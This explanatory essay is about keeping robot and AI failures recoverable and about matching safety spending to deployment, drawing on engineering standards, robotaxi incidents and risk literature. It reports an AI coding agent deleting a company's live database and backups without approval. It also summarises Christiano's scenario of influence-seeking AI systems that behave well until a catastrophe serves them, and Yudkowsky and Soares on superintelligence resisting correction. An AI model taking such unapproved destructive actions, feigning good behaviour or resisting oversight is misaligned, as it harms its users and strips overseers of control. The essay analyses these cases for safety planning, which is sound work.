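# Keeping robotic and AI failures recoverable: how to choose, fund and check safety effort against capability investment

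## Recoverable failures, counter-measures and the two budgets

People can repair the effects of some robot and AI failures, but others cause permanent damage. A warehouse robot, for example, might use a laser scanner to check the floor ahead as it carries pallets. If its designers made it halt whenever it loses the scanner's signal, a broken scanner leaves it stopped in an aisle until a technician replaces the part, and the pallets go out late. Engineers call this halted condition a safe state, meaning one where a machine does no further harm after a fault.

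A software agent often has no such condition to fall back on. An agent here is a program built on an AI model that can run commands, edit files and call other companies' services. In late April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and sent a delete command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that one command removed the live database and the backups stored with it. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the deletion took nine seconds and that nobody had approved it. Stopping the agent after that would not have restored the data, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

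PocketOS recovered its data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane, whom Farrant quotes, still concluded that the industry is connecting agents to live systems faster than it is building safeguards for them.

That is a small version of the general argument that each expansion in the deployment of automated systems should come with matching effort to prevent and repair harm. One bad weekend at one firm can't establish this, and Crane was an aggrieved customer, but the argument doesn't depend on the anecdote. More systems with more access will produce more failures, even if each system fails no more often than before. The technicians, spare copies and hours available for repair, however, grow only if somebody pays for them. Repair capacity is most strained in a correlated failure, when many systems fail at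 once from a shared cause.

### What makes a failure recoverable

A recoverable failure is one that people can notice, stop and repair without losing more than they can bear, and that leaves them able to correct later failures. A failure that meets only some of these conditions is not recoverable.

People soon notice a missing database, but other failures can go undetected for months. *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, includes an example from industrial control systems. Tim Roxey, chief security officer of the body that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid, said that an intruder who got into a component of such a system had, on average, 100 days before the owner noticed. Eric Grosse, a consultant who had worked at a large web company, told the same workshop that such lags surprised him because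 his former colleagues detected failures within minutes.

People also have to know when a failure is over. Richard Danzig of Johns Hopkins University, who closed the workshop, pointed out that the end of a computer attack isn't visible the way the end of a hurricane is, and that an attacker who seems to have gone may only have moved to a different target.

Some losses cannot be repaired. In his keynote at the National Academies workshop, Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, described a successful recovery as one that regains a system's availability (it works), integrity (its software and hardware are sound and up to date) and confidentiality (its secrets are still secret). He thought confidentiality was very difficult, perhaps impossible, to restore once the secrets are public. So an agent that deletes a customer list may do less lasting harm than one that posts it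 online, provided a copy survives. Serious injury, such as a crushed hand, also cannot be undone, whereas a factory can replace a robot's crushed gripper the same afternoon.

Even a complete repair can take too long. Heather Adkins, director of information security at Google, told the National Academies workshop about a small organization that a foreign state had hacked. The staff replaced all the hardware, reinstalled all the software and checked all the data by hand. The repair worked, but it shut the organization for a month. A bank could not survive a closure that long. Bob Blakley of Citigroup noted that regulators may take over a bank that cannot operate for a number of consecutive days.

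The remaining condition, that people keep the ability to correct later failures, is the easiest to lose without anyone minding. If the agent had deleted PocketOS's backups but not its database, no rental firm would have lost a booking that day, but the next ordinary disk fault could have put the company out of business. People can lose skills in the same way. In the closing discussion published by the National Academies, Blakley worried that staff who rely on an AI system lose the skill to do the work themselves, so when the system breaks they can neither fix it nor serve customers without it.

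Railway was better able to correct mistaken deletions after its incident than before. Deletions made through its website had long been reversible for 48 hours, but those made through its API, the interface other programs use to send it commands, took effect at once. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the 48-hour period now applies to both.

Recoverability is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree depends on whose losses are counted. Railway spent some staff time, and PocketOS had a terrible weekend before it got its records back. TechRound relayed Crane's account of the rental firms' customers, some of whom arrived to collect cars while staff could not find their bookings. Restoring the database after the weekend did little for those customers. Danzig made the related point that tolerable delay varies enormously by setting. Some organizations can shut down a system for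 a month to recover it, but the same delay could be catastrophic in an election or a stock market.

It can also be hard to tell during a failure whether it is recoverable. Two weeks before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked for help with a storage volume that an API call had wiped. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS got similarly bad news at first, but Railway then recovered the data. "Permanent" seems to have described the service Railway promised its customers, rather than whether every copy of the data was physically gone. The recovery was a happy surprise for PocketOS, but nobody should rely on getting one.

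### Prevention, mitigation and recovery

A counter-measure is anything people do to prevent a failure, mitigate it or recover from it. Prevention makes the failure less likely, mitigation limits the harm while the failure is happening, and recovery restores the earlier condition afterwards.

For an industrial robot arm, prevention can be a fence that keeps workers out of its reach. Mitigation can be a limit on force. Some robots work beside people and are expected to touch them, so their safety functions keep the speed and force of contact below the level that injures, as OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, explains in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*. Recovery means repairing, testing and restarting the arm.

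The restart can itself hurt someone. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. Makers of mobile robots build in some protection against hasty restarts. According to MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, its robot stops when its scanners detect a person inside a zone that grows with the robot's speed, and stays still until the zone has been clear for at least two seconds.

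The PocketOS case illustrates all three counter-measures for an AI agent, mostly by their absence. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) is Railway's own account of it. The agent found an access token on the user's machine. Programs use such tokens in place of a password, and this one gave access to everything in the customer's account. Prevention would have been a more limited token. Railway also issues tokens for a single project, or a single environment within it, and one that covered only a test environment would not have given access to the live database. Mitigation is the 48-hour delay, during which the delete command has gone through but the data still exists. Recovery is a surviving copy, and Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not customers have set up their own.

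Crane wrote that the command deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable in the customer's control panel. He reports the recovery but doesn't say which copy it came from. A backup that looks unavailable is not much more useful than a deleted one to a customer deciding what to do on a Saturday.

People use these words differently. Stephen Cauffman of NIST, the US standards agency, used "mitigation" at the National Academies workshop to mean any investment in resilience before a disaster, which includes a good deal of prevention. He cited a finding by the National Institute of Building Sciences that each dollar of such spending saves roughly six in later recovery, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio for software agents.

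### Recovery as a design goal

Lampson proposed at the National Academies workshop that computer security should aim to recover easily from breaches and punish the people responsible. He said most people think its purpose is to keep intruders out, but he thought it nearly impossible to keep out all of them. He based his proposal on ordinary life, where fear of jail deters burglars more than an elaborate lock does, and where banks cope with fraud partly by reversing the fraudulent payments.

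Recovery has to be a design goal because nearly everything it needs must exist before the failure. Lampson wanted each system to have a small, secure core that can restart in a clean condition, verify that software comes from its proper source, and keep a log of what happened. A second log, of legitimate work, lets the system replay that work after the restart, whereas restoring a full backup would lose whatever people had done since the last copy. He also pointed to research on "selective undo", which reverses only the harmful actions and their consequences. Adkins liked the idea but pointed out that responders have to know how and when the trouble began, and often they don't.

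Adkins also said that Google measures how often it successfully restores data from its backups, a practice anyone can copy. Many organizations measure how often their backups finish successfully.

Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology objected that other fields, including counterterrorism, have been moving towards prevention. Lampson replied that complete prevention is a comfortable myth. Each position seems right about different failures. Lampson's case is strong when people can reverse the loss, but a recovery plan is no substitute for preventing an irreversible one. Punishing attackers, which is half of his remedy, also carries over badly to AI agents, since there may be no attacker when an agent misreads its task.

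In his closing remarks to the National Academies workshop, Danzig warned that resilience and security have substantial costs that can slow innovation, and that people might over-invest in the wrong ideas. Lampson observed that not every system needs to keep working when part of it breaks. Fred Schneider of Cornell University, who chaired the workshop, agreed, but said that rejecting that goal after considering it is different from never considering it, which he thought was what usually happens with new technologies.

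### Capability investment and safety effort

The organizations that must pay for counter-measures are also paying to improve their systems and sell more of them. Capability investment and safety effort both consist of money, computing power and staff. Capability investment goes to making systems more capable or deploying more of them, while safety effort goes mainly to counter-measures and the research behind them.

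The word "mainly" is there because a lot of work serves both safety and capability. OSHA describes robots that slow down when a person comes near and run at high speed when nobody is around. The sensors that protect the worker also let the factory run the robot faster than it otherwise could. Abdelwahab presents Railway's new connection for AI agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, as a safer route than a raw API command. It may be safer, but it should also bring more agents onto the platform, so the engineers' salaries could be counted in either budget.

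The same problem is more acute with AI models. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. A model that follows instructions is safer, and it is also the one customers will pay for. Capability spillover is the extent to which safety work like this also makes systems more capable. The work is still protective, but a developer might have done it anyway, so a large total for "safety" may be poor evidence of the developer's priorities.

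The biggest budgets of this kind belong to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They also decide how much study and protection each model gets before release.

Training a model means adjusting a vast set of internal numbers, through repeated practice on text or tasks, until the model's outputs score better on some measure. Running a model means using those numbers to answer a question or do a task. A single answer costs almost nothing compared with training, but a popular model produces an enormous number of them.

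Safety work and capability work both use compute, the computing power of specialized chips, which people usually count in chip-hours or dollars. Safety researchers need it because they have to train and run models to find out how the models fail. A developer has a limited number of chips in a given month and can reassign them far more easily than it can retrain its staff, so a dispute about priorities readily becomes one about who gets the compute.

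People often express the outcome as a safety share, which is safety effort as a percentage of a stated total. If a developer uses 40 of its 100 units of compute for research and 60 for serving customers, and its safety researchers use 4 of the 40, its safety share is 10% of research compute and 4% of all compute. Both figures are correct but use different totals, so comparing measured safety shares across companies requires care.

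### Who decides, and in what order

Three kinds of decision-maker set these budgets. The developer of the robot or AI model controls the design and most of the money. An outside funder, such as a charitable foundation, can pay for safety work that developers neglect or that ought to be independent of them. A government can also fund research, and only a government can require a developer to spend money on safety or to prove that a system meets a standard before people use it.

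The decisions depend on one another in a fairly strict order. An organization first has to decide which failures must stay recoverable, and for whom, because a counter-measure can only be judged against a particular failure. It can then choose the counter-measures, work out what they cost, find the money, and check that the work was done and kept pace with spending on capability. An organization that starts with the budget, for example by promising a round percentage for safety, cannot tell whether the amount is enough. Railway had the right counter-measure on its website for some time before the PocketOS deletion, but had not extended it to the API, which the agent used.

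## Deciding which failures must stay recoverable

No organization can make every failure recoverable, and trying to would waste money. For example, a delivery robot that scratches its own paint needs no recovery plan. Understanding why safety effort should grow with deployment helps identify the failures that do need one.

### The matching argument

1. As people deploy more automated systems, they get more failures and come to depend more on the systems.
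2. The harm from each failure grows with the system's reach, meaning how many people, machines and records it can affect.
3. Counter-measures take time to build.
4. So if safety effort lags behind deployment, failures will outgrow the means of repairing them.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and any of them could be false for a particular system. The conclusion follows if repair capacity grows only when somebody pays for it. Saying that developers *should* keep pace adds a value judgment about how much unrepaired harm is acceptable, and to whom.

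The number of failures is the number of systems multiplied by how often each one fails. An operator that grows its fleet tenfold while cutting each robot's failure rate to a twentieth will see half as many failures. So failures increase only where deployment grows faster than reliability improves, which an operator can check in its maintenance logs.

The evidence on dependence is less clear-cut. Geer's *A Rubicon*, an essay on computer security, treats dependence as the source of risk, and its best example is airline pilots. Geer relies on the journalist William Langewiesche, who concluded in writing about the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 that automation reduces a pilot's workload when it is already light and increases it when it is heavy, while manual skills fade. Nadine Sarter of the University of Michigan said this loss of skill was particularly acute among senior long-haul pilots.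 In 2013 *Aviation Week* called for crews to fly a minimum number of takeoffs and landings by hand every six months. All of this is expert judgment rather than measurement, and airlines also became much safer over the decades in which they automated. But it does show that people can lose a skill while the system that replaced it is working well.

A system's reach doesn't always grow when it is deployed more widely. A thousand robots in a thousand unconnected warehouses can each do about as much damage as one robot could. The PocketOS agent could do so much damage because its access token covered the customer's whole account.

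Build times vary even more. Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions and only had to extend it to another interface. In the early 2000s, Microsoft paused new deployment and spent more than $100 million fixing the security of its existing software. Geer thinks manual fallbacks would be the hardest to rebuild. Societies have already paid for the ones they have, but he believes that recreating them after they decay would cost more than any country could raise. He gives no estimate, so his claim supports little more than pricing a fallback before scrapping it.

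### Correlated failure

Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, and its crews can repair 250 robots a day. If the faults are independent, as when motors wear out, about one robot fails a day, and more than five fail on only about one day in 1,700. At that average rate, the crews could look after 2.5 million robots.

Now suppose the robots share one piece of software, and the only fault is a bug with a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of stopping all of them. The average is still one failure a day, but the standard deviation (the typical deviation from that average) rises from about 1 robot to about 100. On nearly every day no robots fail, but when the bug occurs, all 10,000 stop and the crews need 40 days to recover them.

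The company could also split the fleet into ten groups running different software, where each group has the same daily chance of a bug and no bug affects two groups.

| Arrangement | Average failures per day | Robots stopped by one fault | How often a fault occurs | Time to repair them all | Average downtime, in robot-days per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | 1 | About once a day | Same day | 1 |
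| One shared fault | 1 | 10,000 | About once in 27 years | 40 days | 20.5 |
| Ten separate groups | 1 | 1,000 | About once in 2.7 years | 4 days | 2.5 |

(A robot-day is one robot out of service for one day. The downtime figures count a robot repaired on the first day as losing one day, one repaired on the second day as losing two, and so on.)

The average number of failures is the same in every row, but the shared fault causes about twenty times as much downtime as independent ones because most of the robots are waiting in a queue. Splitting the fleet removes most of that extra downtime without hiring more technicians, but it requires writing and maintaining ten versions of the software, which may well cost more than the downtime.

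Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and engineers can sometimes fix all the faults that share a cause at once. If they can reverse a bad software update remotely, they may restart all 10,000 robots in an afternoon. The 40 days apply when somebody has to visit each robot, for example because the update also broke the robots' connection to the engineers.

The company also has about a five in six chance of going five years without the shared fault. Its managers could easily read those years as proof that the robots are safe. Geer describes this as a feedback loop in which longer gaps between bad events lead people to assume they are safe and so depend on the system more.

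Systems can also fail together because one failure sets off the next. Geer calls this cascade failure and says it occurs where systems are both complex and interdependent. A clinic that has never dealt with a particular cloud company may still depend on it through a pharmacy that has. A spare part helps against random wear, but an attacker who knows how to break the part can also break a spare of the same design. An identical copy of buggy software doesn't help either, since it has the same bug. Geer argues for having another way of doing the job that can't fail for the same reason. He points out that the old manual methods rarely shared a way of failing, whereas software usually does, and he wants people to keep using non-digital options such as cash so that they still work when needed.

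The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took a similar worry much further in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines a society that has handed much of its economy, policing and armed forces to AI systems. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then puts some of those systems in conditions unlike any in their training. As they start to fail, conditions become stranger for the other systems, which fail too, and frightened people make the situation worse. Eventually, he thinks, such a society could become unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure".

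In Christiano's full scenario, some AI systems have also developed a tendency to seek influence. They behave well until a catastrophe would serve them better. One commenter objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, and so would police one another. Another replied that many military commanders seized power in China's warlord era without especially strong coordination. The objection somewhat weakens the idea that AI systems would turn on people together, but brittle systems can fail in a cascade without any motive. Christiano said in the comments that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

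His account implies that waiting for a warning may not work. If people fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not agree to pay for expensive precautions until it is too late. He adds that reducing dependence on the machines might itself be very expensive, which is a reason to ask about the cost before depending on them.

### A checklist for one failure at a time

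The same machine can fail harmlessly or fatally, so an organization should put these questions to each kind of failure rather than to each product:

1. Would somebody notice it, and how soon?
2. Can somebody stop it?
3. Can somebody undo it, at a cost that the people harmed can bear?
4. Would it happen everywhere at once?
5. Would people still be able to do the work themselves?

Even a confident answer is unreliable until it has been tested, for example by a timed shutdown, a trial restoration from backup, or a day's work done by hand. People will probably be wrong most often about the last question, whether staff could take over the work. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano notes that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the work quite well. But people may automate that understanding too, and then nobody on the staff would know enough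 to take over.

A failure must stay recoverable if the people it harms could not bear the loss, or if it would leave them unable to correct the next failure. If such a failure can't be made recoverable, the organization has to prevent it or deploy the system more narrowly so that it can't arise. If the failure would happen everywhere at once, the organization should compare its repair capacity with the repairs the whole fleet would need, rather than with those needed on an average day.

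A warehouse might have sixty of the pallet robots that halt when a scanner breaks. One halted robot is easy to notice and repair. A faulty update could halt all sixty at once, but the warehouse can still ship its urgent orders if it has kept a few forklifts and people licensed to drive them. The owner can therefore leave halts to ordinary maintenance. But if a robot crushes a worker's foot, nobody can undo the injury, so the owner has to prevent such collisions before the robots start work.

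Suppose every office of a national agency uses the same AI model to decide claims for disability benefits, and the model wrongly rejects people with one uncommon illness. Every office will make the same mistake. The agency may not notice for months, because many of those people won't appeal and a falling approval rate might look like success against fraud. Christiano warns of a similar problem, in which automated institutions reduce complaints without fixing what people were complaining about. Officials can switch the model off, but the claims keep arriving. If the model decides 4,000 claims a day and the remaining caseworkers can decide 400, each day without it adds 3,600 claims to the backlog. The agency can later pay the people it wrongly rejected what it owes them, but that won't return a home to somebody evicted in the meantime.

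The agency must keep this failure recoverable, and on these assumptions it can't. It could have people recheck a random sample of rejections and keep enough caseworkers to cope with a shutdown. A simpler arrangement would let the model approve claims but send every proposed rejection to a person. That costs more in salaries and doesn't prevent wrongful approvals, but the agency can recover from an overpayment far more easily than a claimant can recover from an eviction.

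### Wildavsky's case for learning from failure

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He argues that resilience usually works better, so he would have distrusted a plan that held deployment back until the counter-measures were ready.

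In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and what would prevent it, which they think is often impossible. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and communications, that people can use whatever goes wrong. The essay *Carrying the Fire* relays one of Aaron Wildavsky's examples, in which a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles killed few people and a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed far more. If richer societies cope better with disasters, then delaying a useful technology may make people less safe by keeping them poorer.

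Much of this supports the matching argument. Repair crews, surviving backups and people who can still do the work by hand are forms of resilience, and somebody has to pay for them before the failure. Wildavsky objects to people who demand proof of safety before any trial, and he seems to be right for failures that pass the checklist. The warehouse owner, for example, will learn more about scanner faults from a month of operation than from a year of forecasts.

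*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) also accepts an exception: when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) points to a condition in Wildavsky's praise of backup parts and competing suppliers: they divide risk only if each can fail without the others failing too, which is not the case when they share a fault.

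Short himself objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society, which does little for people injured by somebody else's experiment. Trial and error also assumes that society can recover from each error, and Short feared that damage to the natural environment might already be nearing a point past which recovery was impossible. He also doubted that new technology deserved all the credit for rising safety, since governments had anticipated some of the dangers, for example by monitoring public health. A developer can't cite a richer society as its recovery plan, because the wealth may belong to somebody else when its customers need help.

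### Perrow and the safeguards that cause accidents

More spending on safety could make things worse. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that added warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow's theory is based on two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly changes the others. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident that no one foresaw, because small faults combine and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents normal, meaning that they are inherent in the system's design.

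Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite another of Perrow's examples. Engineers had put a piece of zirconium inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. The three find Perrow's argument against redundancy compelling, but they think he was wrong to treat redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or loosen the links between parts. They can also limit harm without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they supply lifeboats.

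Dulac and colleagues argue, for example, that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept the coupling loose. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, restrict how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keep planes far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake before it causes an accident. Dulac and colleagues were replying to researchers who had cited air traffic control as proof that organizations can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely.

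This affects which safety measures are worth choosing more than how much safety effort is needed. An agent with five monitoring programs and access to everything could well be more dangerous than one with a single monitor and access to one folder. People usually build tightly coupled systems to gain speed or extra functions, so looser designs usually give up some of those gains. Perrow concluded that nobody should build tightly coupled systems where an accident would be extremely serious. Dulac and colleagues call that too pessimistic, but not building the system is still the sensible choice when a harm is irreversible and nobody has found a simpler design.

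### Whether customers already pay for reliability

A company whose products keep failing loses customers, so developers may already spend about the right amount on safety. This argument fits some failures well. When a warehouse robot halts, the warehouse owner bears nearly the whole cost, notices at once and can buy from another maker next time. Similarly, Microsoft paused its deployments when security had become a serious problem for its business.

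The account is weaker where those conditions are missing. People whose claims the benefits model rejects aren't the developer's customers, and they can't take their claims to a different agency. A fault that stops the whole fleet once in 27 years may never happen while the current managers are in their jobs. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prepare for losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

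Short doubted that companies' short-term interests fit with the kind of trial and error that brings safety, writing that this assumption has "not often stood up to empirical inquiry". He was equally skeptical of governments and unions. One book he reviewed, by the sociologist Lee Clarke, covers a 1981 fire that spread toxic soot through a state office building in Binghamton, New York. The fire code required sealed ventilation shafts near a mechanical room, which would have confined the soot, but the state had exempted itself from the code. Short's verdict is more than thirty years old and predates the companies that now build AI. Still, customer pressure can explain why companies spend money on frequent, visible failures, but it gives little reason to expect them to spend on rare or hidden ones.

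### Whether advanced AI allows a second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject recovery as a goal for the most powerful AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if its aims differed from ours, leaving nobody to repair the failure.

*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage from the book's supporting material that divides history into a "Before" and an "After". AI can't kill humanity or resist correction until the "After" period, so before then developers can test it and fix their mistakes. They have to align the AI (get it to pursue the aims they intend) in the "Before" period, using methods that must keep working in the "After" period under conditions they could never fully test.

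Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space mission. Adler explains in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers can only approximate Mars's atmosphere until the craft enters it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992. It went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit, where no repair crew could reach it. Investigators' best guess was that a valve leaked during the eleven-month flight, vapors built up in the feed lines, and the probe exploded when its engine restarted.

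The usual reply is that AI develops gradually. Today's systems can already do a wide range of tasks, and people can still correct them, so developers will get many attempts at aligning steadily more capable systems. Some failures along the way will be serious enough to learn from. The non-review accepts that there may be such warnings, since an AI that expected more powerful rivals later might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success. But it argues that an AI that could confidently win would still be in a significantly new situation, and good behavior before then might not carry over.

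The philosopher William MacAskill, in an exchange in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares are the ones relying on a single approach, whereas he would pursue many kinds of safety work at once. His critic answers that it's hard to be more than 90% confident that everything in the optimistic case will hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't fully explain some of its premises, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats its central claims as open.

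The two sides disagree less about recovery than they seem to. Hardly anyone thinks people could repair the damage after a superintelligence had taken control, so that failure, like the crushed foot, is one people have to prevent. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones. If they will, spending now on studying and correcting failures is also the best preparation for later systems. If they won't, no recovery budget would be large enough, and the remaining safeguard is not to build the stronger system until somebody can show that the lessons carry over. In either case, recovery still matters for the AI systems in use today, because people can still survive and study their failures.

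## Choosing counter-measures for robots and automated vehicles

Once an organization knows which failures it must prevent and which it can tolerate and repair, it has to choose counter-measures. Machine builders do this in a settled order. Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to stack boxes on pallets inside a fence, and a worker occasionally has to open a gate to clear a jam. The builders first list the hazards. The arm could hit the worker, crush a hand against the pallet, drop a box, or restart while somebody is still inside. For each hazard, they estimate severity (how bad the injury would be) and exposure (how often and for how long anybody is within reach).

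Then the builders try to remove the hazard by design. If they reroute the conveyor so that boxes jam outside the fence, nobody needs to go in, and there is no safety device to break. A lighter or slower arm would also do less harm. Guards and stops, here the fence and a switch that stops the arm when the gate opens, deal with the remaining danger. Warning signs and training come after guards because they rely on people remembering them at the end of a shift. The builders also plan how to free a trapped worker, decide who may restart the arm, and work out how to correct every machine already sold if the design turns out to be faulty.

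### How reliable a stop has to be

Engineers treat the gate switch, the electronics that read it and the brakes that halt the arm as one safety function. They limit how often this function may fail dangerously, which means failing to stop the arm when the gate opens. Two international standards express these limits as levels. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. ISO 13849-1 covers machinery and has five performance levels (PL), from a to e.

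| Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Performance level | Nearest safety integrity level | Failures per year in 1,000 machines, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | None | 600 |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | b | SIL 1 | 60 |
| 1 to 3 in a million | c | SIL 1 | 18 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | d | SIL 2 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | SIL 3 | 0.6 |
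| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | None | SIL 4 | 0.06 |

(The last column assumes that each machine runs 6,000 hours a year.)

These rates apply to functions that a machine uses often. For functions used less than once a year, such as closing an emergency valve in a chemical plant, IEC 61508 limits the chance of failure each time they are needed, from 1–10% at SIL 1 down to 0.001–0.01% at SIL 4.

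ISO 13849-1 sets the required performance level (PL) for a hazard using three either-or questions: whether the injury could be serious and permanent, whether anybody is exposed often or for long, and whether the person could avoid the harm. Here the injury could be serious and permanent because the arm can crush a hand. If the worker goes in once an hour for one minute, the builders may count the exposure as low, because it takes up less than a twentieth of the working time and happens less than once every fifteen minutes. The worker could hardly dodge the arm at full speed. These answers give PL d, so the gate function must fail dangerously less than once per million hours.

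Different answers would change the requirement. If the worker had to go in every ten minutes, exposure would count as high and the gate function would need PL e, which is ten times stricter. If the builders slowed the arm enough for the worker to step aside, PL c would be enough. A slower arm can therefore make the stop cheaper, but it moves fewer pallets per hour.

One cell that just meets PL d would have a dangerous failure about once in 170 years. A thousand of them would have about six a year, and if a worker opens the gate every hour, a failure at that cell would soon endanger them. The three questions are about the danger to one person at one machine, so the required level stays the same however many machines a company sells. A company whose sales are growing may therefore need to do better than the standard requires.

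ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, uses these levels. Its 2011 edition set a default of PL d for a robot's safety functions, with enough duplication that no single fault could disable them. The 2025 revision states the requirements for each function more explicitly, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

Failure rates describe parts that break at random. A programming mistake has no such rate, so the standards deal with software mainly through rules on how engineers write, review and test it. Even perfectly reliable software can carry out the wrong action if its information about the surroundings is wrong, which is a much more serious problem for a vehicle on a street than for a robot arm behind a fence.

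### Safe states for machines that cannot simply stop

The gate switch works because a fixed arm has a safe state that is easy to reach. When the power goes off, spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its motors. Cutting its power makes it fall, and a robot as heavy as an adult can badly hurt anyone it lands on.

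The robot could crouch under power and switch off once it is stable, but this needs working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of those may be the reason for the stop. Builders can also set a required reliability for the balancing system, or keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. Another option is a wheeled base that stays upright without power, which removes the hazard by design and may work almost as well in a warehouse with flat floors.

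Stopping safely is harder for a drone than for a robot on the ground. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organization RAND, proposes that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then reach a designated area and wait for repair. A ground robot in a crowded plaza could stop until its path is clear, but a drone with nowhere to land needs a place to crash without killing anyone.

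Standards for walking robots are at an early stage. ISO project 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. It was still a working draft in 2025, when companies had already begun testing humanoid robots in factories and warehouses. Nobody can certify a robot against a working draft, so early customers have had to rely on the maker's own risk assessment and on keeping people at a distance.

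### What an automated car does when something goes wrong

Stopping isn't always safe for a vehicle, because a stopped car may block an ambulance. The industry calls a vehicle's safe state a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that this name overstates how safe the state is. The standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and some other action might carry less risk.

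Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had several responses to malfunctions, which it described in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's regulator of paid rides (Cruise, 2024). If a malfunction only degraded a car's driving, the car could still pull over at the roadside. If the car had partly lost its main driving system, a backup would slow it gradually while steering it out of places such as intersections. If it had lost the main system completely, it would stop quickly in its lane. So the cars with the most serious faults were likely to stop in the worst places, and a field crew had to retrieve them.

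Remote assistance is for cars that still work but whose software can't determine how to proceed. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, employs people to answer questions sent by the driving software (Insurance Journal, 2025). The car then continues to drive itself.

A whole fleet recovers from a defect through a recall. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and remedy it. An early software example is Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, which followed a collision between one of its cars and a San Francisco bus in March 2023. An operator can update software far faster than a garage can replace brakes, but a bad update would reach every car just as fast and cause a correlated failure. Each update is therefore worth trying on a small supervised group of cars first.

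### The Cruise collision of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car had just begun to brake when it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

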